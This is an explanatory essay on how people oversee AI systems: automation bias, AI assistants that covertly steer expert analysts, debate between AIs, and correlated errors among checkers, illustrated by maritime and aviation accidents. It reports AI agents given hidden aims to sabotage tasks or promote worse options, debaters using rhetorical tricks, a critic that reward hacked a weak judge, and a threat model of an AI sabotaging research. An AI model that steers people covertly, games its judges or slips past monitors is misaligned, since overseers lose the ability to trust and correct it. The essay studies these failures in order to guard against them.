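Jain and colleagues conclude that the right kind of help changes as people improve. This is plausible because skilled raters find the useful evidence themselves and make more correct judgments that a wrong verdict could overturn. But the benefit could also have disappeared because the original gain was partly luck. Testing new and practised raters at the same time, with and without evidence, would distinguish these explanations.

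Something similar happened in breast screening. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a test in which 50 professional readers interpreted mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers found significantly fewer of the difficult cancers with the software. Six people are too few to show how large the effect is, and some of it may be regression to the mean, since these six were picked out as the best. Even so, given both results, it is risky to test an assistant on beginners and then give it to experts.

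### Harder and more varied questions

Fact-checking single sentences is a narrow task. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried similar methods on 1,886 questions from nine existing tests covering specialist knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and the detection of deception. Rishub Jain also led this project, so it is not an independent replication. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small model, and more than 420 people recruited online supplied the human answers.

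Sending doubtful questions to people raised accuracy here only from 68.9% to 69.3%. The human majority was right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect method of choosing between the two answers would have reached only about 78%. The AI's confidence was also of little use in identifying those questions, because it was about as high on wrong answers as on right ones.

The researchers then selected the 191 questions on which the AI was least confident, and showed people its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. On the questions set aside for testing, this raised human accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. People improved by 17.4 percentage points where the AI's answer was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. About two thirds of the total gain therefore came from people adopting answers the AI already had right.

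The AI alone scored 37.7% on these questions. The test portion contained 122 of them, so the difference between 37.7% and 38.3% is less than one question.

The wrong answers did no visible harm, unlike the verdicts in the DeepMind study. The second suggestion may have helped, since it could be right when the first was wrong. People who get fewer than three in ten questions right also have few correct answers that an assistant could lead them to abandon. Many of the questions were meant for specialists, who would have more correct answers to lose.

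Xu and colleagues also tried splitting each question into smaller parts. The AI answered the parts it was confident about, people answered the others, and the AI assembled a final answer. On the low-confidence questions, this raised accuracy by 10 points in a fact-finding test, 25 points in a test on long passages and 18 points in an exam of expert questions. Each test had few of these questions, so the exact figures are unreliable. The method gave no improvement on any of the three deception tests. The researchers suspect that the parts covered what a conversation was about but not whether one of the speakers was deceiving the other.

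The deception tests are the closest of these tasks to a monitor's work. One of them, SHADE-Arena, uses AI agents instructed to carry out a hidden harmful task alongside an ordinary one. The human majority answered 42.2% of its questions correctly without help, and GPT-5-mini answered 57.8% correctly. These people were not security reviewers, but an AI company would want a monitor, human or AI, to do far better.

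### When both answers are defensible

All of these questions had a right answer, but much of the work people give to AI agents does not. An analyst has to decide what to measure, which cases to include and how to treat ambiguous evidence, and two competent analysts may choose differently. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts make these decisions themselves and an agent does the rest.

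Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* with 50 people who practise causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect. Each spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, evaluating a programme that advised farms in a fictional cooperative. They then had to recommend whether the cooperative should expand or end the programme.

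Getting to a recommendation required four analytical choices, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

- measuring productivity by crop yield per hectare or by yield for each unit of operating cost
- comparing farms by their adjusted levels of productivity or by how much they changed over time
- assessing the programme for all member farms or only for those that had enrolled
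- counting every farm equally or giving more weight to farms that produce more

For each choice and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the participant's agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the instructions also required the agent to stay honest, never falsify data, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

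Participants chose the agent's option in 86% of the four analytical decisions. If they had ignored the agent completely, they would have agreed with it about half the time, because a coin had chosen its side. Suppose that participants follow the agent in a share s of decisions and ignore it in the rest. Then

s + (1 − s) ÷ 2 = 0.86

which gives s = 0.72. So the coin flip appears to have settled 72% of the decisions, and this agrees with the 72-point effect that the researchers estimated directly.

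Many participants probably had no opinion before the agent gave one. The agent stated its preference first in 77% of decisions, and in 39% the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But the agent also changed opinions that participants had already expressed. When it disagreed with a position the participant had taken, the participant switched 60% of the time, which was 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

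The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 points, which was not significant (p = 0.069). KIberblick reports that the researchers warned against being reassured by this. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's preferences on the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4% before it would expand the programme. A different measure or set of farms could presumably move the estimate across that threshold.

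### Why this is influence and not error

This trial doesn't show that the analysts made mistakes or over-relied on the agent, because the researchers deliberately chose decisions on which neither option was wrong. An analyst without a strong view who accepts a competent colleague's suggestion isn't being foolish, and may have saved time for something more important.

The agent also seems to have prevented many errors. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 55% of analyses done without it had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. On these figures, a manager who cared only about sound work would want every analyst to use the agent.

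*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) reports less favourable results from 20 professionals who used an agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. The experts more often broke up the task and examined the agent's output, so they finished less of the test. People chose how much to delegate, so the link between delegation and invalid solutions may exist because weaker analysts delegated more. The two studies also used different tasks, and neither measured the error rate a manager would see in her own team's work.

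An AI assistant's influence on people matters for oversight even when the assistant makes no errors, because a reviewer who looks only for mistakes can miss it. Suppose a coding agent has to decide how much testing a change needs, and reasonable engineers disagree. An agent that always argued for less testing could gradually lower a company's standards, even if each of its decisions was defensible.

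The participants' explanations would not have revealed the agent's role either. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. None of them suspected that somebody had assigned the agent its preferences.

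The 15% figure is easy to over-interpret, because people asked why they chose a measure normally give the reason rather than say who first suggested it. The participants also remembered most of their decisions accurately, unlike the pilots who "remembered" signs of an engine fire that had never appeared. So they may not have been hiding anything or deceiving themselves. But an auditor reading their explanations still could not have told which choices were really the agent's.

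Experience didn't reliably protect people, according to IT之家, and neither did education, self-rated expertise or distrust of AI. The Transmitter describes an earlier experiment, unrelated to AI, in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The agents' valuations followed the listed price as closely as those of undergraduates did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, but the agents largely denied it.

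Several limitations make it hard to apply the 86% figure directly to ordinary work. The agent was told to argue for one side, and the trial used a single task with synthetic data. The participants knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and almost a third had worked as analysts for two years or less. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after 17 people had started. A confident colleague making the same arguments might have been just as persuasive, but the trial had no human adviser for comparison.

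But unlike a colleague, the agent could be advising thousands of other analysts at the same time. When the researchers ran it without assigning it preferences, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Several analysts using it could therefore reach the same recommendation and appear to confirm one another, even though they had mostly accepted the model's default choices. IT之家 reports that the researchers also worry about similar false consensus in AI safety reviews.

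### The same wrong mark with two labels

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) provides the missing comparison with a human adviser. In the experiment, 1,339 teachers in Greece reviewed a student's exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI had. The mark was always wrong, since the fair mark was 8 for some teachers and 2 for the rest. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct.

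The researchers measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points away.

| Suggested mark | Average distance from the fair mark, colleague's label | Average distance from the fair mark, AI's label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers corrected the harsh mark less when they thought it came from an AI. Goulas and colleagues estimate the difference at 22%, using a regression that adjusts for the teachers' subjects, regions and other characteristics. Without those adjustments, the difference is about 14%. For the lenient mark, believing it came from an AI made no significant difference.

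Either way, the effect is 0.2 or 0.3 of a mark on a ten-point scale. Teachers gave marks far from the fair one under both labels, although the checklist practically gave them the answer. The suggested mark itself may have influenced them much more than the belief that it came from a machine. The experiment can't confirm this, because every teacher saw a suggested mark, and some might have missed the fair mark even without one.

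The researchers' explanation for the effect is less convincing. They attribute most of it to teachers seeing the harsh AI as more competent than the harsh colleague, but they also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both the harsh and the lenient case. The teachers gave these ratings after marking the work, so they could have been justifying the marks they had just given. Younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers seemed to defer more to the harsh AI mark, though the differences between groups were too uncertain to rely on.

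The lenient case matters more for AI oversight, because an overseer's worst mistake is usually to approve bad work. The AI label made no detectable difference in that case, just as it made little difference to the physicians who received wrong advice from an AI or a human expert. Overseers therefore need some protection against taking an adviser's conclusion as their starting point, whether the adviser is a human or an AI.

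### Mammograms, sentences and hidden aims

The DeepMind results closely resemble those from the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. The very experienced radiologists scored 82.3% with right suggestions and 45.5% with wrong ones, and raters who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning scored 86% and about 45%. The tasks have little in common, so the closeness of the figures is a coincidence, but the pattern is the same. The DeepMind study also had an unaided group, which the mammography experiment lacked. Those raters were right on 61.5% of the sentences that the AI got wrong, so misleading advice accounts for about 16 of the 41 points between 86% and 45%. The rest comes from the help that good advice gave and from the greater difficulty of the sentences that the AI got wrong.

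In both settings, people with little skill also benefited from good advice but still did worse than the machine, while skilled people's performance could fall further when the advice was bad. Automation bias therefore seems to carry over from reading scans to checking AI output, at least for short tasks on which the assistant is often wrong.

The experiments leave out most of what makes advanced AI hard to oversee. Reviewers in the DeepMind study judged one sentence at a time, and the assistant was wrong on about four in ten of the doubtful ones. Nobody had to find one harmful action among thousands of harmless ones, or follow several days of an agent's work. None of the experiments tested whether people with an assistant could catch harmful behavior by a frontier model. SHADE-Arena comes nearest, but its agents had been told to sabotage tasks, and a small model helped the people trying to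 catch them.

The assistants in these experiments were also honest. Their errors were accidental or came from a wrong mark that the researchers had supplied. The Anthropic agents had hidden preferences but argued truthfully for a defensible option. An assistant trying to get a bad change approved could select only the evidence that favors it, and quotations like those that helped the DeepMind raters might then mislead them.

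Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated their options for everyday decisions before and after talking to an AI. Some of the AIs had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option. These AIs shifted people's preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 points in emotional ones. More than three quarters of the people who consulted them still called them helpful. But the participants were choosing fitness trackers and ways to handle a quarrel with a friend, and they had no code or test results to check the advice against.

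## Does it help the judge to hear two AIs argue opposite sides?

The AIs that steered people towards a worse option in Sabour and Liu's experiment had no opponent. In a debate, a second AI would have had a reason to point out what was wrong with their advice.

### The case for debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AIs that know more than the people judging them. A person picks the winner of each debate, and training rewards that AI. The proposal depends on false claims being easier to expose than to defend. A dishonest debater has to defend every part of its story, while its opponent needs to find only one flaw.

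The judge doesn't have to understand the whole dispute either. Suppose an AI claims that a change of 10,000 lines of code is harmless. Its opponent replies that the harm is in the second half, then in the first quarter of that half, and so on. If each reply at least halves the disputed code, no more than 14 replies narrow it to a single line, and the judge only has to read that line. This assumes the harm sits in one line, which is often untrue of real code. Irving and colleagues proved more generally that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can make only quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes problems thought to be far too hard for the judge to solve alone.

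The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge makes no mistakes on the final step. Irving and colleagues had tested debate only in a basic experiment with images, and they wrote that finding out whether it works with human judges would take significant research.

Debate also looks like a natural remedy for automation bias, because a judge who hears two AIs disagree has no single AI verdict to accept.

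### An adviser who is wrong half the time

Most of the early experiments compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. Julian Michael and colleagues introduced this comparison in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Their judges answered questions about a text that only the advisers could see, and did better with two opposing advisers than with one. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the judges' errors under consultancy happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found a similar advantage for debates between language models. They also found that stronger consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often.

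The benefit of debate is less clear when the debaters have no text that is hidden from the judge. Zachary Kenton and colleagues, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), used weaker AIs as judges and found that in such cases the judges did about as well after a debate as when they answered directly.

In all three studies, the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. This makes it easy to compare good and bad advice, but someone who always believed the consultant would score only 50%. In practice, an overseer would be tempted to defer to an AI that is right far more often. So even if judges do better with debate than with a consultant, that doesn't show they would do better than by simply deferring to such an AI.

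*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) gives enough detail to show how much this matters. In the study, 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, judged factual claims about the disease. Each person gave an answer, heard from either two AI debaters or one AI consultant, and answered again. The table combines the results for sceptics and non-sceptics.

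| What the judges heard | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63% | 70% |
| Consultant, all sessions | 61% | 60% |
| Consultant arguing for the truth | 62% | 84% |
| Consultant arguing for a falsehood | 61% | 37% |

Debate beat consultancy by 10 percentage points. But suppose the consultant had been right a fraction p of the time, and people had responded to good and bad advice at the same rates. Their accuracy would have been

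84p + 37(1 − p)

which passes debate's 70% once p exceeds about 0.7. With a consultant who was right 90% of the time, they would have scored about 79%, and always believing it would have scored 90%. These are rough figures, since people might trust a consultant more if they knew it was usually right.

The last row of the table is a much better argument for debate. Judges scored 24 points lower when a single adviser argued for a falsehood. People with mainstream views abandoned a correct answer in 23% of consultancies but only 9% of debates. Kenton and colleagues found the same trade-off when they let the AI choose which answer to defend. Compared with debate, their AI judges did slightly better with a consultant that chose correctly and much worse with one that didn't.

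*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) proposes a different test, which scores a procedure by how much it favours telling the truth over deceiving the judge. This score is more useful for training AIs than for a reviewer, who also needs to know whether she is improving on the AI's own answer.

### An AI that is right three times in four

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who chatted with a language model answered more questions correctly than either the people or the model did alone. This well-known result suggested that overseers could improve on the AI's answer without a debate.

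Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the transcripts. On the test of factual knowledge, people who ended up with the right answer had sent fewer messages on average than those who ended up with the wrong one (4.5 versus 5.6, and 3.6 versus 5.8 in a replication). Longer conversations should have helped if people had succeeded by questioning the model until its mistakes showed. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often answered by themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's.

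The message counts are weak evidence for this, because a hard question could cause both a long conversation and a wrong answer. The explanation also doesn't fit the other half of Bowman's experiment, a reading test on which conversation length made no difference. But if people did work this way on factual questions, the benefit would disappear as models improve. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 of 100 questions, and the model gets 60% right whether she knows them or not. Together they score 30 + 0.6 × 70 = 72, which is 12 more than the model alone. If the model is right 98% of the time, they score 98.6, which is only 0.6 more than the model alone. She doesn't catch any of the model's mistakes on the other 70 questions in either case.

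Recchia and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which people would know few of the answers. They gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. The assistant, an early ChatGPT model called GPT-3.5, initially answered three of each person's four questions correctly. The researchers told people that it was right most of the time, but not always. People made a guess, questioned the assistant for as long as they liked, and answered again.

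Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but accepting the assistant's initial answer every time would have scored 75%. The assistant's initial answer was wrong on one question for each person, and 72 of the 192 people still got that question right. In 20 of these cases, the assistant switched to the right answer during the conversation, so the person may have followed it. In another 40, people caught it contradicting itself or worked out the answer from its replies. A model that made the same mistake consistently would be harder to catch this way.

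Before questioning the assistant, half of the participants also read two arguments it had written, one for each answer. This very short debate made the conversation sway them less toward the assistant's own answer. On average, the conversation multiplied the odds people gave to that answer by about five if they had not read the arguments, and by about three if they had. Someone who started undecided would end up 83% sure of the assistant's answer without the arguments and 74% sure with them.

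People who read both arguments were also more accurate when the assistant was wrong, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance. Overall, they scored 73% and the others 69%, which is not a significant difference. Their stated probabilities matched the truth less well than the others' did, probably because they doubted an assistant that was right on three questions out of four.

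### Looking things up

In the second experiment, people had more time and could use the internet. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers saw GPT-4's answer and explanation, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. Half the freelancers also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4.

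The freelancers answered 74% of the questions correctly without the list and 73% with it. Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answers and also scored 73%. Two of them scored higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Ten people are too few for a reliable comparison, but GPT-4's answers don't seem to have helped much.

More worryingly, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before, even when it was wrong. This happened even in a later group paid a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. An explanation can contain many true statements and still reach a false conclusion, and people may have become more confident each time they confirmed one of the true ones.

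Some of these questions may also have been misleading, so that research would have led people towards the wrong answer even if they had never seen GPT-4's. The experiment can't separate the two effects, because everyone in the main groups saw the AI's answer first. Still, a reviewer who reads the assistant's verdict before checking it will probably check it less independently than they think.

Recchia and colleagues (2026) caution in the published version that their results apply only to the simple procedures they tested and are weak evidence about assisted oversight in general. The DeepMind raters who saw an argument for each verdict did not do significantly better than unaided raters either. But in both studies people read prepared arguments, and neither side answered the other.

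### Full debates with human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested longer debates with more recent models. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over statements about little-known developments in science and technology. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. Each judge read one debate, and about half began with a false belief about the general topic.

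Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Among judges who questioned a single consultant instead, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The gain from debate looks large partly because the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages imply that 38 of 92 judges were right before the debate and 53 after it, and 53 of 92 is not clearly better than guessing. Another group read debates before discussing them with other judges, and their accuracy rose from 52% to 63% before the discussion began. That gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests, but it makes a modest benefit from debate more likely.

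Debate seems to have helped people who knew little about the subject, but they were still far less accurate than they would have been if they had asked an AI and believed its answer. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than the debaters, answered about 85% of the same questions correctly without any debate. Its accuracy fell to 79% when it read a debate, though the drop was not statistically significant.

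Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetorical tricks such as technical jargon, logical fallacies and padding could sway human judges. They gave 369 people debates about detective stories, in which one AI accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a trick. The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. The researchers used only tricks that had already swung at least one AI judge, so typical rhetoric might have a smaller effect.

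Liu and colleagues also report that people were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may explain less of this gap than it appears to, because the experiment used only four stories, and the truthful side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two. The same gap could appear if the two stories in which the truthful side spoke first were easier.

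The debaters in this experiment used tricks because the researchers told them to. Training can produce the same behaviour without instruction, as Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise its own solutions, with a weaker AI as the judge. In early runs the critic learned to write longer and longer criticisms, and it won almost every time because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words solved this. The judge then stayed reliable for much longer than it did without a critic, and the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% rather than 72.6%. Human judges have different weaknesses, but an AI that has learned to win their approval would presumably find some of them.

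### Human error in the safety case for debate

How much these weaknesses matter depends on what the debate is for. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) considers the use of debate in training. A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a particular use of a system is acceptably safe. This one concerns an AI that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results.

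The argument has four steps. Training must teach the AI to debate well, and debating well must require it to give correct answers almost all the time. Further training during use must keep the error rate low. Finally, the AI must work in a setting where it would need many bad actions to cause serious harm, such as a sealed data centre that the company regularly resets.

Human judges matter in the second step, where Buhl and colleagues distinguish random errors from systematic ones. Suppose that judges pick the wrong side in 20% of debates, at random. The honest side still wins 80% of the time, so training rewards honesty over thousands of debates. Now suppose that judges are wrong in all debates about one kind of statistical claim, which make up 5% of the total, and right in the rest. These judges are 95% accurate, but they could be more dangerous for training than the first group because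 they teach the AI to give false answers about that kind of claim.

Automation bias and the preference for padded arguments are both systematic errors. Buhl and colleagues suggest measuring such errors in trial debates on subjects like mathematics, where the right answer is known. They acknowledge that the results might not apply to other subjects and that nobody yet knows how low the error rate must be. They also suggest giving judges better tools, selecting them more carefully, and letting debaters block claims on which people are likely to be biased. They expect good human judgment to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure, and they don't think current techniques make the overall argument strong.

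*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for departing from practice in safety-critical industries, where a safety case is meant to guide hazard reduction throughout a system's life.

The distinction between random and systematic errors is less useful when a person has to decide a single case. Random errors average out over thousands of training debates, but a reviewer who approves a harmful code change because of a random error has still let it into the company's code.

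### What debate does not fix

The experiments suggest that an opposing argument reduces commission errors, the form of automation bias in which people follow wrong advice. But this works best when the judge doesn't know which side the AI would have chosen by itself. A reviewer usually does know, because an agent that submits a code change would presumably choose the side that supports it. Recchia and colleagues warn that knowing or guessing the AI's answer could bias a judge before the debate starts.

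Debate also creates a problem if one AI must always argue against the work. In the example of 1,000 code changes, the reviewer would hear a case against each of the 950 harmless ones as well as the 50 harmful ones, so the mere existence of an objection would not help her tell them apart, as a flag from a monitor would. If she judged these debates with the 70% accuracy of Rahman's participants, for harmful and harmless changes alike, she would approve 15 harmful changes and reject 285 harmless ones. If she followed her assistant's ratings instead, she would approve 10 harmful changes and reject 30 harmless ones.

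An expert reading code might do much better than members of the public judging medical claims, especially if the critic had to point to something the expert could test. In the detective experiment, people whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. The people who focused on physical evidence may just have been more careful readers, but a critic would certainly find it harder to fake a failing test than to write a confident paragraph that is wrong.

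Omission errors are harder to fix, because a critic can only raise a problem it can find. In both Rahman's and Carro's experiments, the two debaters were copies of the same model. If that model wrongly believes a piece of borrowed code is safe, neither copy is likely to mention it. Forcing one copy to argue that the code is unsafe may not help much. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found the effect in its title with AI judges, so the copy arguing for the truth would probably be less convincing. Buhl and colleagues describe a related problem, the obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can find with the computing power it has. In both cases, the judge could correctly weigh everything she heard and still approve the change.

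## What can the overseer check against when the AI also supplies the evidence?

A judge in that position needs evidence that comes from neither debater. She may also wrongly believe she has it, because reports that look separate can come from one source. In 1995 the officers of a cruise ship made this mistake, and the ship ran aground.

### The Royal Majesty

The *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston around midday on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in its official report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), that the antenna cable of the ship's GPS receiver came loose about 52 minutes after departure. Without a satellite signal, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the ship's speed and heading and ignores wind and current. Over the next day and a half, the wind and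 sea pushed the ship to the west. It hit a shoal near Nantucket at 10.25 pm on 10 June, about 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The receiver did give a warning. It chirped for one second in a chart room behind the officers' console, then displayed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a screen about three inches high. The officers on watch all knew what the letters meant but testified that they had not seen them. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to read that mark. The manufacturer had expected a failed receiver to send blanks or a frozen position. So the map on the radar display continued to show the ship on its planned track.

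The officers had plenty of other information about where they were.

| What the officers had | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Map on the radar display | GPS receiver |
| Hourly positions plotted by hand on a paper chart | GPS receiver |
| Autopilot's comparison of the GPS position with its own estimate | Dead reckoning on both sides, once the signal was lost |
| Second officer's report that he had seen a buoy | GPS receiver |
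| Radar target that the chief officer took for another buoy | Radar, but he identified it from the GPS position |
| Loran-C, a radio navigation system | Transmitters on land |
| Lights and discoloured water that the lookouts reported | Sight |

According to the NTSB, the autopilot calculated its own position by dead reckoning and sounded a loud alarm if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. This was a useful check until the receiver also began using dead reckoning. The two positions could then agree while the ship drifted away from both.

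The captain had his officers plot the ship's position by hand, apparently as a check on the automation. They took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the NTSB concluded that the plotting "in no way verified" those coordinates. He also asked whether they had seen the buoys that marked the shipping lane. The second officer said he had seen one, though he hadn't. He later testified that he said so because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". The captain thought he was getting an eyewitness report, but the officer had relied on the GPS position.

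The chief officer had reported the earlier buoy in good faith. A target appeared on his radar at about the time, bearing and distance he expected, and glare from the setting sun kept him from confirming it by eye. Although the radar worked independently of the GPS receiver, he relied on the GPS to interpret what the radar showed. A reviewer who reads an AI's summary before opening the code could misread the code in the same way.

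Only the last two sources in the table could have exposed the error. The lookouts reported high red lights, probably on Nantucket's radio towers, which ships in the lane can't normally see. Later they reported blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. The chief officer testified that he had compared GPS with Loran-C at 5 p.m. and 6 p.m. and found them about a mile apart. This is hard to believe, because the gap should have been about 14 miles by then if the ship had drifted steadily. After the grounding, Loran-C showed the ship's actual position. The NTSB concluded that the accident might not have happened if the autopilot had compared the two systems and sounded an alarm when they disagreed.

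The officers' trust in GPS, which had worked well for three and a half years, looks like automation bias. But comparing the map with the paper chart more often, even every five minutes, would not have helped, because the two would have agreed perfectly.

### The 737 MAX

In October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing 189 people. The Indonesian investigation, as reported by the Los Angeles Times (2019), found that an automated system called MCAS had pushed the nose down because of wrong data from a single sensor. The sensor, a small vane, measures the angle at which the aircraft meets the air.

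The aircraft had two of these vanes, but MCAS relied on one. AVweb's *Lion Air* explains that an alert should have appeared when their readings differed, but that Boeing had not enabled it correctly. The crew also didn't know that MCAS existed. The Indonesian findings, which World of Aviation reproduces, list the lack of guidance in manuals and training as a factor that made it harder for pilots to respond.

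These pilots could feel that something was wrong, but without the alert or any knowledge of MCAS, they had little chance of tracing the nose's movement to a bad sensor. They were not trusting an aid too much, so their case shows that losing independent feedback can cause an accident without any automation bias.

A second 737 MAX crashed less than five months later, in Ethiopia. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes the Ethiopian investigators, who named MCAS acting on erroneous sensor data as the most probable cause. The NTSB disputed parts of their report. It found that the sensor's vane had broken off after hitting something, most likely a bird, and noted that Boeing had informed operators about MCAS four months before the crash. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports the NTSB's view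 that the crew could have recovered the aircraft with existing procedures. But regulators had required airlines only to pass on Boeing's instructions, and pilots received no formal training.

Even if the NTSB is right, the crew had to diagnose the fault in an emergency close to the ground. Someone overseeing an AI will usually have more time, but she still needs to know beforehand which inputs her assistant uses and what its output looks like when one of them is wrong. Comparing two vanes or two AI monitors can also show only that one of them is wrong, not which one.

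### How much a second checker adds

Suppose the software company from the earlier example asks its reviewer to read all 1,000 code changes without seeing the assistant's output, and blocks a change if either of them objects. The assistant misses 20% of the 50 harmful changes, as before, and the reviewer misses 30%. The share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and r is the correlation between the misses. The first term is the answer if the two err independently. The second is the covariance, which is the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations. (An event that happens with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)) when 1 stands for "it happened" and 0 for "it didn't".)

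If the misses are independent, both checkers miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of the harmful changes, or 3 out of 50. A correlation of 0.5 between their misses adds 0.5 × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 9.2 percentage points, which brings the total to between 7 and 8 out of 50.

| Correlation | Harmful changes that both miss | Reviewer's miss rate on the 10 that the assistant misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 of 50 | 30% |
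| 0.25 | 5.3 of 50 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 7.6 of 50 | 76% |
| 0.76 (the maximum here) | 10 of 50 | 100% |

The reviewer catches 35 of the 50 harmful changes in every row, so a test of her work alone would give the same score each time. But in the last row, she catches none of the harmful changes that the assistant misses.

A less accurate checker can therefore be more useful. Suppose the company replaced the reviewer with a second AI that missed 20% of harmful changes, and its misses had a correlation of 0.5 with the assistant's. Six harmful changes would get through. A person who missed half of them, independently of the assistant, would let five through.

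Complete independence is unlikely even if the checkers never communicate, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose half of the 50 harmful changes are easy to catch and half are hard. The assistant misses none of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones, while the reviewer misses 10% and 50%. Their overall miss rates are still 20% and 30%, but 5 changes now get past both of them, instead of the 3 expected if their errors were independent. In Cusacovich and colleagues' simulated consultations, doctors often made the same wrong diagnosis as the assistant without having seen its answer.

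The company may not notice the correlation. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second, and the company might estimate the number of harmful changes the same way. Suppose there are 50. If the checkers are independent, the assistant catches 40, the reviewer catches 35, and both catch 28 of the same changes, so the estimate is 40 × 35 ÷ 28 = 50. With a correlation of 0.5, they would share about 32.6 catches, and the estimate falls to 43. Together they would have found just over 42, so the company would conclude that they had missed at most one harmful change, when they had missed 7 or 8. To measure the correlation, the company needs cases with known answers that both checkers have judged separately.

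### When the overseen AI describes its own work

A reviewer might read an agent's explanation of a code change, the agent's stated reasoning and an assistant's summary, all of which may come from a single source. If the agent has misunderstood what a function does, its explanation will contain the mistake, and an assistant that summarises the explanation without examining the code will repeat it. Like the officers' paper chart, the summary agrees with its source because it was copied from it.

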